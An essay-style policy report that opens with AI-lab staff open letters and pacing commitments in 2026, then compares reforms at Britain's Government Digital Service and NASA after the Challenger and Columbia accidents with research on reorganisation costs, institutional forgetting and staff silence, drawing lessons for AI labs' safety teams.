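The request was also easy for executives to support because it required nothing of their companies at the time. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI said the world might one day need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Staff got much less support from executives when they asked for something that would have lost their employers business. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that, earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand employees had urged the two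 companies to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI. Both companies later signed contracts with the Pentagon.

Outsiders cannot tell how far "Pacing the Frontier" changed conduct, because the Hugging Face attack came shortly before it. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but Axios reported that Sam Altman said the attack had forced it to. Anthropic's pause followed its own break-ins. The letter may have made it easier for Amodei and Altman to promise in September to admit outside evaluators, by showing them how many of their staff would approve.

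The US government also acted, though not clearly because of the letter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This requirement followed from the September accord. Three proposals in Congress would give the government a way to slow a company down by letting a new regulator block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December.

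Thezvi reports in *AI #197* that by December OpenAI had published figures on the "perplexity" of its models over time and suggested using them to help set the pace of frontier AI development. This later step is close to what the signatories wanted. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a fast fall from one model to the next suggests fast progress. Rivals could use such figures to decide whether to slow down together, but only if someone other than OpenAI could check them.

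## Two earlier reforms: Britain's Government Digital Service and NASA after its shuttle accidents

People who rate AI companies depend largely on what the companies choose to reveal. Official investigators have had much better access to two older organisations that tried to change how their staff worked. Auditors have repeatedly examined Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), founded in 2011. Investigators questioned NASA staff after the agency lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

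### "Start with user needs"

The government set up GDS after a 2010 review by the entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox recommended a single website for public services and one team in the Cabinet Office with overall responsibility for them. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Tom Loosemore, a former deputy director of GDS, told MPs that government had arranged its services around its own convenience and that of its suppliers, and that GDS's founders wanted to arrange them around citizens' needs.

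"Start with user needs" is the first of the *Government Design Principles*, which GDS first published in 2012. It includes a warning that what users ask for "isn't always what they need". Researchers therefore watch people try to get something done instead of relying on what they say they would like. For instance, a department may think of its service as an application for a provisional licence, while the applicant is trying to learn to drive and wants to know whether her eyesight is good enough. In *We need to talk about user needs* (2015), GDS told its teams to treat whatever officials said about users as an assumption until they had checked it with real users, even for services used by civil servants.

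Small teams of designers, programmers, researchers and policy officials then built a rough "alpha" version, tested it with users, released a "beta" version to the public and kept correcting it after it went live. A team that misunderstood its users could find out in weeks, before it had spent most of its budget.

GDS also used assessments to make departments follow its methods. From April 2014 its assessors examined every service with more than 100,000 transactions a year at three stages, and a service had to pass before it could go live on GOV.UK, the government's website. According to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017), departments passed 66 per cent of the 283 assessments up to December 2016, so the assessors were willing to fail services.

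GDS also had control over money, since departments needed its approval for digital spending above £100,000. According to Global Government Forum's *Mike Bracken, former head of the Government Digital Service (GDS)*, Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, had secured this power and protected GDS politically while it put pressure on big suppliers and took websites away from departments. Control over spending made GDS harder for departments to ignore than if it had only given advice, for example about user research.

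The National Audit Office found that in 2015–16 the control team spent 47 per cent of its time on requests for less than £1 million, which produced 1 per cent of the savings. Raising the threshold to £1 million would have freed that time, but GDS would also have lost much of its influence over the services people use, because many of the small requests were for digital projects.

### What GDS built and saved

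GDS launched GOV.UK in October 2012 and had moved every department's website to it by December 2014. GOV.UK replaced 1,882 other sites within about three years. GDS also reported that its spending controls had saved £1.3 billion in the five years to April 2016. That figure came from projections in departments' business cases, and auditors judged in 2013 that only 41 per cent of such savings were likely to last. If the same share held for all five years, the lasting savings would be about £530 million, still far more than GDS's budgets over the period.

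Changing whole services was harder than changing websites. In 2012 GDS and the departments chose 25 heavily used services to redesign from end to end. By March 2015, 15 were live and five more were in public trials. GDS had cost and benefit figures for 22 of the 25, and expected benefits to exceed costs in only 12. In nearly two-thirds of the 25, the new website had not led anyone to rebuild the older systems behind it.

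The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) describes many services as still having a "digital veneer". People can apply for Pension Credit online, for example, but caseworkers then retype the information into several old systems. GDS had studied applicants' needs closely, but caseworkers also use the service, and fixing their part of it meant changing systems that belonged to the department that ran the service.

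### Verify

GDS's identity service, GOV.UK Verify, failed partly for the same reason. It began public trials in October 2014. People who needed to prove who they were, for example to claim a tax refund, chose a private company from a list, and that company checked their identity and confirmed it to the relevant government department. GDS chose this design to avoid building a single government database of citizens.

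The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) compared its targets with the results:

| Measure | Target or forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People signed up | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million by February 2019 |
| Government services using it | 46 by March 2018 | 19 by early 2019 |
| Sign-ups that succeeded at the first attempt | 90% | 48% |
| Benefits, 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million (revised estimate) |

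Verify and its predecessor had cost at least £154 million by September 2018, or about £43 for each person who had signed up. Auditors could not reproduce even the lower estimate of Verify's benefits.

The published success rate also overstated how well the service worked, because it left out people who gave up before finishing. In January 2017 the private companies verified 71 per cent of completed applications, but only 44 per cent of visits in which someone pressed "start now" ended with a verified identity. GDS did not track how many verified people could then use the government service they wanted. Some could not, because the department's old records stored their details differently.

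GDS had not followed its own first principle when it planned Verify. According to the National Audit Office, GDS never fully analysed how existing services identified their customers or how departments held the data. Departments were users of Verify too, but they had little reason to adopt it. They were charged £1.20 for each confirmed identity, and also had to write new matching software and help people who got stuck. Many kept their own login systems. Only the tax authority paid for its use between 2016–17 and 2018–19, though the Cabinet Office had invoiced others. In October 2018, after more than 20 reviews of the programme, the Cabinet Office announced that government funding would stop in March 2020.

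### Why GDS lost authority

Maude and GDS's founding head, Mike Bracken, both left their posts in 2015. Bracken's successor lasted less than a year. In 2019 a Commons committee concluded that GDS had "lost its way", and blamed a lack of political leadership since Maude's departure and the loss of senior officials, according to Global Government Forum's *UK’s digital strategy has lost momentum, say MPs*. Loosemore had already told the committee much the same, according to Computer Weekly's *GDS has lost momentum, MPs told* (2018).

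Lack of money was not the reason GDS lost authority. Its annual budget rose from £37 million in 2012–13 to £150 million in 2016–17. Its staff grew from 228 to 653 between 2013 and 2016, though temporary workers made up 41 per cent of staff at one point in early 2016.

*Dynamic capabilities in the public sector*, a study by Rainer Kattel and Veiko Takala based on interviews with current and former staff, offers another explanation for GDS's loss of authority. GDS succeeded in spreading its skills across government. A department with good designers of its own has less need of a central team and more confidence to argue with it, so GDS may have lost some of its authority because of that success.

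Both explanations are plausible, and they apply to different parts of the work. Departments could learn user research and carry on without GDS, but sharing a login system still needed a minister, because no department could make the others do it. Even so, a stronger minister might have made Verify more harmful. Verify's success rate was 48 per cent, so forcing every department to use only Verify would have kept many people from their benefits.

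### What lasted

GOV.UK lasted, and so did many of the working methods. The 2025 review cites a survey of 76 English councils and other local authorities in which 61 per cent said they referred to the government's development process for digital services, though GDS had no power over them. Other governments set up similar units. Clarke found in *Digital government units* that these shared a set of beliefs about user-centred design and early delivery but differed widely in their powers.

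GDS also made a second attempt at an identity service, GOV.UK One Login, which had more than 3 million accounts by October 2024. By March 2026, 13.2 million people had used it to prove their identity, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026). This was more than three times the number Verify had reached by early 2019.

The wider reform did not last as well. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's review found that 47 per cent of central government services still had no digital route, and that public satisfaction with digital services had fallen from 79 to 68 per cent in a decade. Only four of the main departments had a digital leader on their executive committee. The review's explanation was that senior officials "are not paid, promoted, or valued" for improving digital services or making them reliable. The department had reason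 to emphasise problems, because it published the review on the day it launched an enlarged GDS as the remedy. But the review drew on a survey of 120 public organisations, and its account of the old systems behind modern websites matches what the auditors found eight years earlier.

The enlarged GDS took back the Central Digital and Data Office, which the government had split off from it in 2021. It also regained the spending controls it had lost that year, according to Trendall in Civil Service World. These changes restored something like the original design after four years. In June 2026 MPs still found no detailed, measurable plan for digital government, according to a summary of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026).

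### The seals on Challenger's boosters

A bad website wastes people's time and its designers soon hear about it, whereas NASA's shuttle managers had to judge a danger that might not become apparent for years. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets.

Morton Thiokol built each booster in sections. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 millimetres thick, sealed each joint between sections. The second ring was a backup for the first. When the booster ignited, pressure bent the metal and widened the gap in the joint. A ring had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second, but cold rubber springs back slowly.

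The term normalisation of deviance comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who traced in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how NASA and Thiokol came to accept damage to these rings. Each time, engineers saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, studied it, and found reasons to treat it as an acceptable risk. The next flight then succeeded, which seemed to confirm their judgement.

| Date | What engineers found | What they concluded |
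|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In tests, the joint opened under pressure, when the design required it to close | Thiokol thought the rings would still seal; some NASA engineers objected |
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 1.3 mm into a first ring | Flaws in the protective putty had let the gas through |
| December 1982 | The second ring might not work as a backup | NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived the rule requiring one |
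| February 1984 | More erosion | Calculations put the worst possible erosion at 2.3 mm, and a test ring sealed with 2.4 mm missing |
| January 1985 | Soot had got past first rings on the coldest launch so far, at 12°C | The second rings had held, so the risk was acceptable |
| April 1985 | Gas had burned through a first ring in a nozzle joint, to a depth of 4.3 mm, and damaged the second | The first ring had never sealed properly, and a stronger leak test would catch this in future |

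The original design allowed no erosion. After a shuttle flew safely with 1.3 millimetres of it, engineers worked out how much more a ring could lose and made that figure the new standard. When the damage exceeded that standard in April 1985, they explained it as a different kind of fault. NASA placed a formal constraint on launches that summer, but a manager waived it for every flight that followed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to calling the remaining rubber a safety margin, because the rings were not designed to erode and any erosion showed that something was wrong.

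On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 12°C. NASA's managers challenged their evidence. The engineers had found soot after a flight launched at 12°C, but also after one launched at 24°C, so temperature did not seem to explain it. Thiokol's managers talked privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

Both sides were looking mainly at flights with damage, but the commission later looked at the undamaged flights as well. All four launches at 17°C or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 launches at 19°C or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300. The commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data, which makes the pattern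 look somewhat stronger than it was. The pattern was still a very good reason to wait for a warmer day, and everyone who needed to see it already had the figures.

The commission blamed poor communication and managers who put pressure on a contractor. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, including NASA's demand for numbers rather than hunches, although she had expected to find that they knowingly broke rules to keep to the schedule. She also concluded that years of accepting damage had shaped what they saw as normal. She still thought schedule pressure mattered, because long before that evening it had affected which questions people thought reasonable.

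Her explanation shows better than the commission's why so many competent people agreed for so long, but it fits some of the people involved less well. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could cost lives. He had not come to regard the damage as normal, but he could not stop a launch.

### How the reforms wore away before Columbia

NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. It redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and the joint caused no further accidents. It also created a safety office whose head reported to NASA's administrator, and moved control of the shuttle programme from Houston to headquarters in Washington, because the commission thought the space centres had kept problems to themselves.

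The redesigned booster joint held up better than the organisational changes NASA made after the Challenger accident. Over the decade before 2003, the shuttle programme lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power, and its workforce, including contractors, fell from about 30,000 to 17,500. In 1996 NASA moved control of the programme back to Houston and handed much of the daily work to a single contractor. The safety office survived, but safety staff at the space centres got much of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Each change saved money immediately, but the added risk did not show as long as the shuttles returned safely.

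On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam weighing less than a kilogram broke off Columbia's fuel tank and struck its left wing. The damage let in hot gas when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA had treated the foam much as it had treated the O-rings. The specifications allowed no debris to hit the shuttle, yet foam had come off in 65 of the 79 flights for which there were usable pictures. Because shuttles had always returned safely after foam strikes, managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers asked for a study but let the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's, go ahead before it was due.

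The schedule gave managers a reason not to look closely at the foam problem. NASA had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and stopping to fix the foam would have meant missing that date. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the deadline.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers refused because nobody could show that the pictures were essential, but the engineers could hardly show this without seeing the damage. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same difficulty in 1986, when managers expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe. The safety representatives at the managers' meetings said little. Pictures might have mattered, since the board thought another shuttle, Atlantis, could possibly have rescued the crew.

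The board concluded that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident as the External Tank foam". Vaughan worked with the board, so its findings are not a fully independent test of her theory. But the flight records and budgets support the comparison without relying on her work.

### The independent technical authority

The board wanted to separate decisions about safety from decisions about cost and schedule. It recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. Headquarters would pay the engineers, and they would have no responsibility for the programme's budget or launch dates.

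NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer and gave named engineers the power to rule on particular systems. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, reorganised it so that much of it ran through the engineering departments of the space centres. This put decisions closer to the people who knew the hardware, but also closer to the programmes that gave the centres their work.

The clearest test came that summer. Foam had come off again on the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, and NASA had then grounded the shuttle for almost a year. At the review before the next launch, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both advised against flying until NASA had redesigned another part of the foam. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight ended safely.

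The reform had changed who knew about the danger. In 1986 the senior officials who approved the launch had not heard about the Thiokol engineers' objections, whereas Griffin heard objections from two of NASA's most senior officials and had to take responsibility for rejecting them. But the episode also showed that the authority could not stop a launch if the administrator wanted to go ahead. The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, just as the flights before Challenger didn't prove that the O-rings were safe.

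The accident record is also weak evidence. The shuttles flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew. Two of the first 113 flights had ended in disaster, and if the risk had not changed, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been (111/113)²², or about 68 per cent. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated the new authority in 2005 and found that it could either sustain itself or gradually lose its influence. A growing number of waivers would reveal the decline, but only after the risk had risen.

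Some later evidence suggests that NASA kept the habit of hearing objections. In August 2024 it decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule home empty and leave the capsule's two astronauts on the space station, although Boeing thought the capsule was safe. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, cited both lost shuttles when he explained the decision. However, NASA could be cautious because the astronauts had another way home.

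### Users, incentives and memory

The Challenger commission found that managers at Thiokol, which sold NASA the boosters, had reversed their advice partly to accommodate NASA. NASA had asked for permission to launch, but it needed to know that the joint might fail. The crew needed to know this even more, and nobody told them about the engineers' objections. GDS's warning that people do not always ask for what they need applies here too, but user research would not have been enough, because astronauts could not discover a bad seal by trying it out. GDS could correct a form after watching someone fail to fill it in.

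Both reforms worked best when they made managers get approval from someone outside their own project, as GDS's spending controls and NASA's technical authority did. Neither reform changed what the managers' careers depended on. A British official could still win promotion without fixing an old computer system, and a shuttle manager still had a launch date to meet. Outside approval has to continue for as long as those incentives do, which makes it vulnerable whenever a sponsor leaves or a budget shrinks.

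GDS built some of its knowledge into GOV.UK and into assessments that every large new service had to pass, so people used that knowledge in their work. It maintained its written guidance less well. The National Audit Office found broken links, missing pages, and advice on one technical subject scattered across two official documents and at least 11 blog posts. The heavy use of contractors made this worse, because they take their knowledge with them when they leave. By 2023 contractors also cost an average of £182,000 a year, about three times as much as permanent staff.

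NASA had thousands of pages on Challenger, but few of its managers had to use them when they assessed the foam. The Columbia board contrasted this with the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its own people since 1996, although it had no part in the accident.

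## What comparative studies of institutional reform find

The Government Digital Service and NASA are well documented because people had strong reasons to investigate them, so their reforms may not be typical. Other researchers have compared dozens or hundreds of reforms. Their studies leave out details such as who warned whom, but they can estimate what a reorganisation usually costs and how often it achieves anything. Most of this work is about governments, since AI labs publish too little for outsiders to make similar comparisons.

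### What a reorganisation costs

The best figures are in the National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010). Auditors identified 93 reorganisations of British departments and public bodies between May 2005 and June 2009, and surveyed the 51 most significant. These cost about £780 million, an average of £15 million each. The organisations reported £550 million of this. Many of them had listed activities that cost money without saying how much, so the auditors estimated the other £230 million from similar changes elsewhere.

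Staff costs accounted for £320 million, including redundancy payments and pay rises for people who now worked alongside better-paid colleagues. Information technology cost £153 million and property £116 million. The auditors thought their total was too low, partly because it left out the time a new organisation takes to work at full speed. Three-fifths of respondents reported a short-term fall in morale, and a third reported a fall in productivity. The total also left out lost expertise and institutional memory, which the auditors considered a real cost but could not estimate.

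They found even less information about benefits. None of the departments they surveyed had set a measure of what its reorganisation was meant to achieve, and one finance director told them, "it was never made clear what the intended benefits were". Among public bodies that work at a distance from ministers, 73 per cent had set some measure. The Department of Health, for example, spent £61 million on reorganising its health bodies and was on course to save £255 million. Reorganisations can therefore save more than they cost, but most departments could not tell whether theirs had.

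Governments can also underestimate these costs. When ministers decided to abolish 262 public bodies, the Cabinet Office expected the transition to cost £425 million, but auditors warned that it could cost £830 million (Johnstone, 2012, *Whitehall underestimates costs of scrapping quangos, says NAO*).

One reason for the poor planning is that prime ministers often reorganise in a hurry. White and Dunleavy's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* drew on interviews with senior civil servants who had worked on mergers and splits over 30 years. Prime ministers who were new or in difficulty often rearranged departments to show they were having an effect, and many announced the change at short notice. White and Dunleavy called the results "usually poorly managed and always costly". They wanted better planning and more scrutiny by Parliament, not an end to reorganisation.

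The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* later added the value of lost working time to the £15 million direct cost of a new department. Civil Service World's *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* puts that loss at £19 million, so the cost that never appears in the accounts can exceed the direct cost. Rishi Sunak's 2023 reorganisation created four departments, including the one that now runs the British AI Security Institute. The Institute for Government warned that the reorganisation could cost more than £100 million and take years, according to The Independent's *Rishi Sunak’s Whitehall shake-up could cost over £100m, says think tank*.

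A small organisation doesn't have to set up a new ministry when it reorganises, so it mostly loses staff time. Suppose a body of 100 people, about the size of the British institute, reorganises and loses 20 per cent of its output for six months. That is 100 × 0.2 × 0.5, or ten person-years of work. If the new structure then makes everyone 5 per cent more productive, the body gains five person-years a year and needs two years to make up the loss. If a new director reorganises it again after one year, it loses another ten person-years when it has recovered only five.

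### Whether reforms achieve their aims

In *A Government that Worked Better and Cost Less*, Hood and Dixon (2015) examined three decades of attempts to make British central government cheaper and better. They found that administration costs rose by two-fifths in real terms over the period to 2010, while the civil service lost a third of its staff. The cost per civil servant therefore more than doubled, but this doesn't mean departments were paying twice as much for the same person, since they had moved a good deal of work to outside contractors. Formal complaints and legal challenges also rose sharply.

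These figures are good evidence that a government can cut its staff without cutting its costs. They are weaker evidence that the reforms made government worse, because nobody can observe what would have happened had Britain not reformed its civil service. Costs might have risen faster without the reforms, and people may simply have become more willing to complain.

In *Searching for impacts in performance-oriented management reforms*, Pollitt and Dan (2013) drew on 519 studies from many countries to analyse New Public Management, a family of reforms that brought business methods such as targets, contracts and competition into European governments. According to *The impacts of the new public management in Europe*, an earlier paper on the same collection, most of the studies dealt only with changes inside the organisation, such as new procedures. A minority measured outputs (the work the organisation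 did), and very few measured outcomes (what the work achieved). For an AI safety institute, the number of models it tested would be an output and a fall in accidents would be an outcome.

Where researchers had measured outputs or outcomes, a substantial share had stayed the same or got worse. Pollitt and Dan concluded that understanding of these reforms was "both fragmentary and fragile". A weakness of their method is that a simple count gives flattering evaluations the same weight as careful ones, and their collection included consultants' reports as well as academic research.

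Results also depended heavily on where a government tried a reform. Dan and Pollitt (2015), in *NPM Can Work*, reviewed studies of New Public Management in central and eastern Europe and were more optimistic than the many academics who had argued that it did not suit the region. A reformer who copies a successful method from another country, or another lab, should therefore find out what it depended on there.

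### What repeated restructuring does to staff

A single reorganisation may do little lasting harm if people have time to recover from it. In *More reforms, less innovation*, Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen (2017) studied what happens when people don't have that time. They scored the mergers, splits, new tasks and changes of legal form up to 2013 at 45 public bodies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, giving a major reform 3 points, a moderate one 2 and a minor one 1. They then divided each reform's points by the number of years since it happened, squared the result and added up the squares for each body. A major reform two years before the survey added (3/2)², or 2.25, while one ten years before it added only 0.09.

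The top manager of each body then rated, from 0 to 6, how well "innovation", "risk taking", "willingness to experiment" and "creativity" described it. Bodies with heavier reform histories had less innovative cultures, even after the researchers allowed for their size, age, main task and legal type. The researchers got a similar result when they simply counted reforms. This check matters because the formula gives so much weight to recent events that it might have measured the shock of the latest reform instead of the effect of repetition.

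They explain the result by "threat rigidity", a theory from psychology that when people in an organisation feel threatened, leaders make more of the decisions themselves and staff keep to safe routines, which leaves little room for new ideas. The study did not measure whether leaders had taken over more decisions. Because it relied on a survey at one point in time, it also could not rule out that the bodies ministers reorganised were already sluggish.

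In *Repetitive reform*, Wynen, Verhoest and colleagues followed 34 Flemish bodies from 2012 to 2016 and found that absence from work rose significantly when major reforms came close together. This is a better test because absence records don't depend on managers' opinions of their own organisations, and because following the same bodies over several years makes it less likely that the reformed ones had been worse all along. Budget cuts that came with the reforms could still explain part of the rise.

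The results from Norway are the most relevant to organisations that rely on staff to report danger. Wynen, Kleizen and colleagues (2020), in *Just keep silent…Defensive silence as a reaction to successive structural reforms*, combined staff surveys from 2006 and 2016 with a database of changes to state agencies. They found that repeated restructuring affected "defensive silence", in which people keep quiet because they fear the consequences of speaking. Kleizen (2020), in *Legacies of the past*, reports that repeated restructuring made staff see more risk in raising controversial subjects. He distinguishes defensive silence from "acquiescent" silence, in which people say nothing because they think speaking would be useless. A ban on retaliation may help an engineer who is afraid of her manager, but it will not help one who has given up because she gave the same warning to three managers in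 turn and each of them moved on.

The Norwegian findings suggest that OpenAI's staff would be more afraid to speak up after the company's repeated changes to its safety teams. But outsiders cannot separate the effect of those changes from the effect of dismissing three safety researchers.

Repeated reform may also make an independent agency less independent. *Keeping a watchful eye in times of turmoil* finds that staff at frequently restructured agencies pay more attention to political signals. This matters for the American AI institute, whose testers have good reason to think about which results the White House would prefer, even if nobody there has asked them to change one.

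The source of a change seems to matter too. Kleizen interviewed 15 senior managers of Belgian public bodies, prompting them with a timeline of each body's reforms. The managers described changes imposed by politicians as more frustrating than those their own organisation had started or helped to shape.

Most of this research comes from one group at the University of Antwerp, whose members use the same theory and many of the same records, so their studies support one another less than independent studies would. The researchers are careful not to present their results as a case against reform. In *De impact van veelvuldige structurele hervormingen op publieke organisaties*, Verlinden, Van Doninck and colleagues (2021) ask only that leaders consider the changes an organisation has already been through before they change it again.

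### Why organisations forget

In a 2009 article, "Bureaucracies Remember, Post-Bureaucratic Organizations Forget?", Christopher Pollitt linked institutional memory to the way governments organise their work. Officials in a traditional bureaucracy stayed for decades, kept files and followed settled procedures. Newer public bodies reorganise more often and rely more on short contracts, consultants and temporary teams, so they can lose knowledge in several ways at once. The question mark in the title is appropriate, because officials do not necessarily know what is in their ministry's old files.

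Alastair Stark, a political scientist, has studied what governments in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand did with the findings of official inquiries into disasters. He treats forgetting as failing to use knowledge of the past as well as failing to store it. An agency can keep an inquiry's report on its website and still forget the lesson if staff turnover and restructuring have removed the people who could explain why it mattered. He and his colleague Brian Head also point out that governments sometimes forget on purpose, for example because a new minister may prefer not to hear that a predecessor tried the same scheme and failed.

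Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple had put numbers on forgetting in 1990. They used the records of American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. The yards made very similar ships in large numbers, so changes in the labour they needed for each ship indicated how much they had learned. Earlier learning curves had assumed that a yard never lost what it had learned. Argote and her colleagues allowed for loss:

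*K*ₜ = *λK*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ

Here *K*ₜ is the usable knowledge at the end of a period, *λ* is the share of the previous stock that the organisation keeps, and *q*ₜ is the new experience it gains. If an organisation keeps 75 per cent of its knowledge each year and learns nothing new, it has 0.75³, or about 42 per cent, of the original stock left after three years. The table starts with a stock of 100 units and adds a hypothetical 60 units of new experience each year.

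| Year | Left of the original stock | From new experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 60 | 135 |
| 2 | 56 | 105 | 161 |
| 3 | 42 | 139 | 181 |

This organisation knows far more after three years than it did at the start, so its managers may not notice that it has lost more than half of its original knowledge. This is harmless if the lost knowledge was obsolete, but it may include the reason for an inconvenient safety check.

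The model's main limitation here is that it treats all knowledge alike. A lab refreshes its knowledge of how to launch a product with every launch, but it gets almost no new experience of disasters. Its knowledge of rare dangers will therefore shrink as in the second column unless it deliberately teaches people about them. To keep that knowledge at 100 units, it would have to replace 25 units a year through training, drills or reviews of past incidents.

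The rate of forgetting is uncertain. Argote and her colleagues estimated that the shipyards kept about 75 per cent of their knowledge from one month to the next, which would leave 3 per cent after a year without production. Peter Thompson went back to the shipbuilding records in 2007 and found much slower forgetting. Argote's team also found no clear sign that staff turnover caused the loss, perhaps because the yards had divided the work into simple, standard jobs. A researcher who knows which safety tests give false alarms is much harder to replace than a worker with one standard task.

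### Reform in name only, and the alternative of small steps

The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock explain why reform in name only is so common. They call it isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes that have the coloured bands of venomous ones. A government in a poor country may copy another country's procurement law or anti-corruption agency because donors reward the resemblance. Donors can see a new law at once, but it takes years to find out whether officials obey it. A copied agency survives because it looks right, so its staff have little reason to make it work. For instance, the monitoring group Global Integrity gave Uganda a near-perfect score for its anti-corruption laws, although corruption remained widespread.

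An experiment in India shows how staff and managers can make a rule ineffective. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster studied a scheme in Rajasthan in which nurses had to stamp the time on a card to prove they were at work, and could lose pay for absence. Attendance rose at first. Then the local health administration let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and by the eighteenth month the scheme had no effect, even though the rule and the machines were still in place.

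Andrews and his colleagues recommend "problem-driven iterative adaptation", in which reformers start with a problem that people in the organisation recognise, instead of a solution from elsewhere. They get permission to experiment, try something small, check quickly whether it helped, and adjust it before the next attempt. They also involve the people who will do the work, not only senior managers and outside experts.

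Suppose a lab's testers see each model nine days before launch, and their warnings never delay a launch. A conventional reform would create a safety office with its own director. Under the step-by-step method, managers might instead let one senior tester postpone the next launch by three days. If she sees a fault and doesn't use the power, they would ask her why. If she feared for her bonus, they would protect it in the next trial. If the power works, they could give it to more testers and allow longer delays. After a few launches, the lab might still need a safety office, but managers would know what authority to give it.

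Philipp Krause, writing for the Overseas Development Institute in 2013, argued that an institution a government copies for show can still acquire a real function later. Likewise, employees of a lab that copied its safety framework from Anthropic might be able to appeal to that framework in a dispute.

The method is also hard to test because each project is supposed to take its own path, which leaves researchers with no fixed treatment to compare with an alternative. Much of the favourable evidence comes from case studies by people who support the approach. Economists and political scientists have known the case for gradual change since at least 1959, when Charles Lindblom defended "muddling through", so supporters should have more rigorous results by now.

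The objection about power seems stronger. Executives will readily permit experiments that require them to give up little, but a series of these may never change the bonuses or launch dates that cause the problem. Small steps are also a form of trial and error, so they carry the danger that David Robinson saw in that method at OpenAI. A lab could safely use them to improve how testers report their concerns, but not to find out how many hacking agents it can run at once.

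### From large old bodies to small new ones

The £15 million average is almost useless for estimating an AI lab's costs, because a lab that moves a safety team to another division doesn't have to merge two pay scales or end a lease. The lab does lose working time, which may hurt it more than it would a ministry. If a lab launches a model every two months, a safety team that works below its usual capacity for half a year will be below capacity for three launches.

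Age and size could make the effects of reform on staff stronger or weaker. A two-year-old institute has fewer routines to disrupt, but also fewer to fall back on when its director leaves. Wynen and colleagues found that neither age nor size had a significant effect on how innovative the Flemish bodies were, but they did not test whether reform does more damage to young organisations.

The job market probably matters more than either. A Norwegian official with secure employment and few comparable employers may stay and keep quiet. A researcher whom several labs want to hire can leave, so a survey of those who remain might find little fear of speaking up even though the organisation had lost much of its expertise. Lab executives also choose their own reorganisations, whereas politicians often imposed them on the Belgian managers. A lab's safety researchers, however, may have had no more say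 than Belgian civil servants did.

Growth weakens institutional memory even when few people leave. If an organisation of 100 doubles in size each year and loses 15 per cent of its original staff annually, it has 400 people after two years, of whom only 72 were there at the start. A newcomer who asks a random colleague why a rule exists has a less than one in five chance of reaching one of the original staff. The studies of established public bodies do not cover this situation, so they may well understate how fast a growing lab loses institutional memory.

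The National Audit Office proposed that departments begin a reorganisation with a "cool-off" period, in which ministers would change only the reporting lines and most staff would stay where they were. Departments would then hold a review after two years before making more permanent changes. This approach would suit a young organisation well. Two years is too long for a lab, but a trial lasting three launches would show managers whether the new reporting lines helped before they decided to break up a team.
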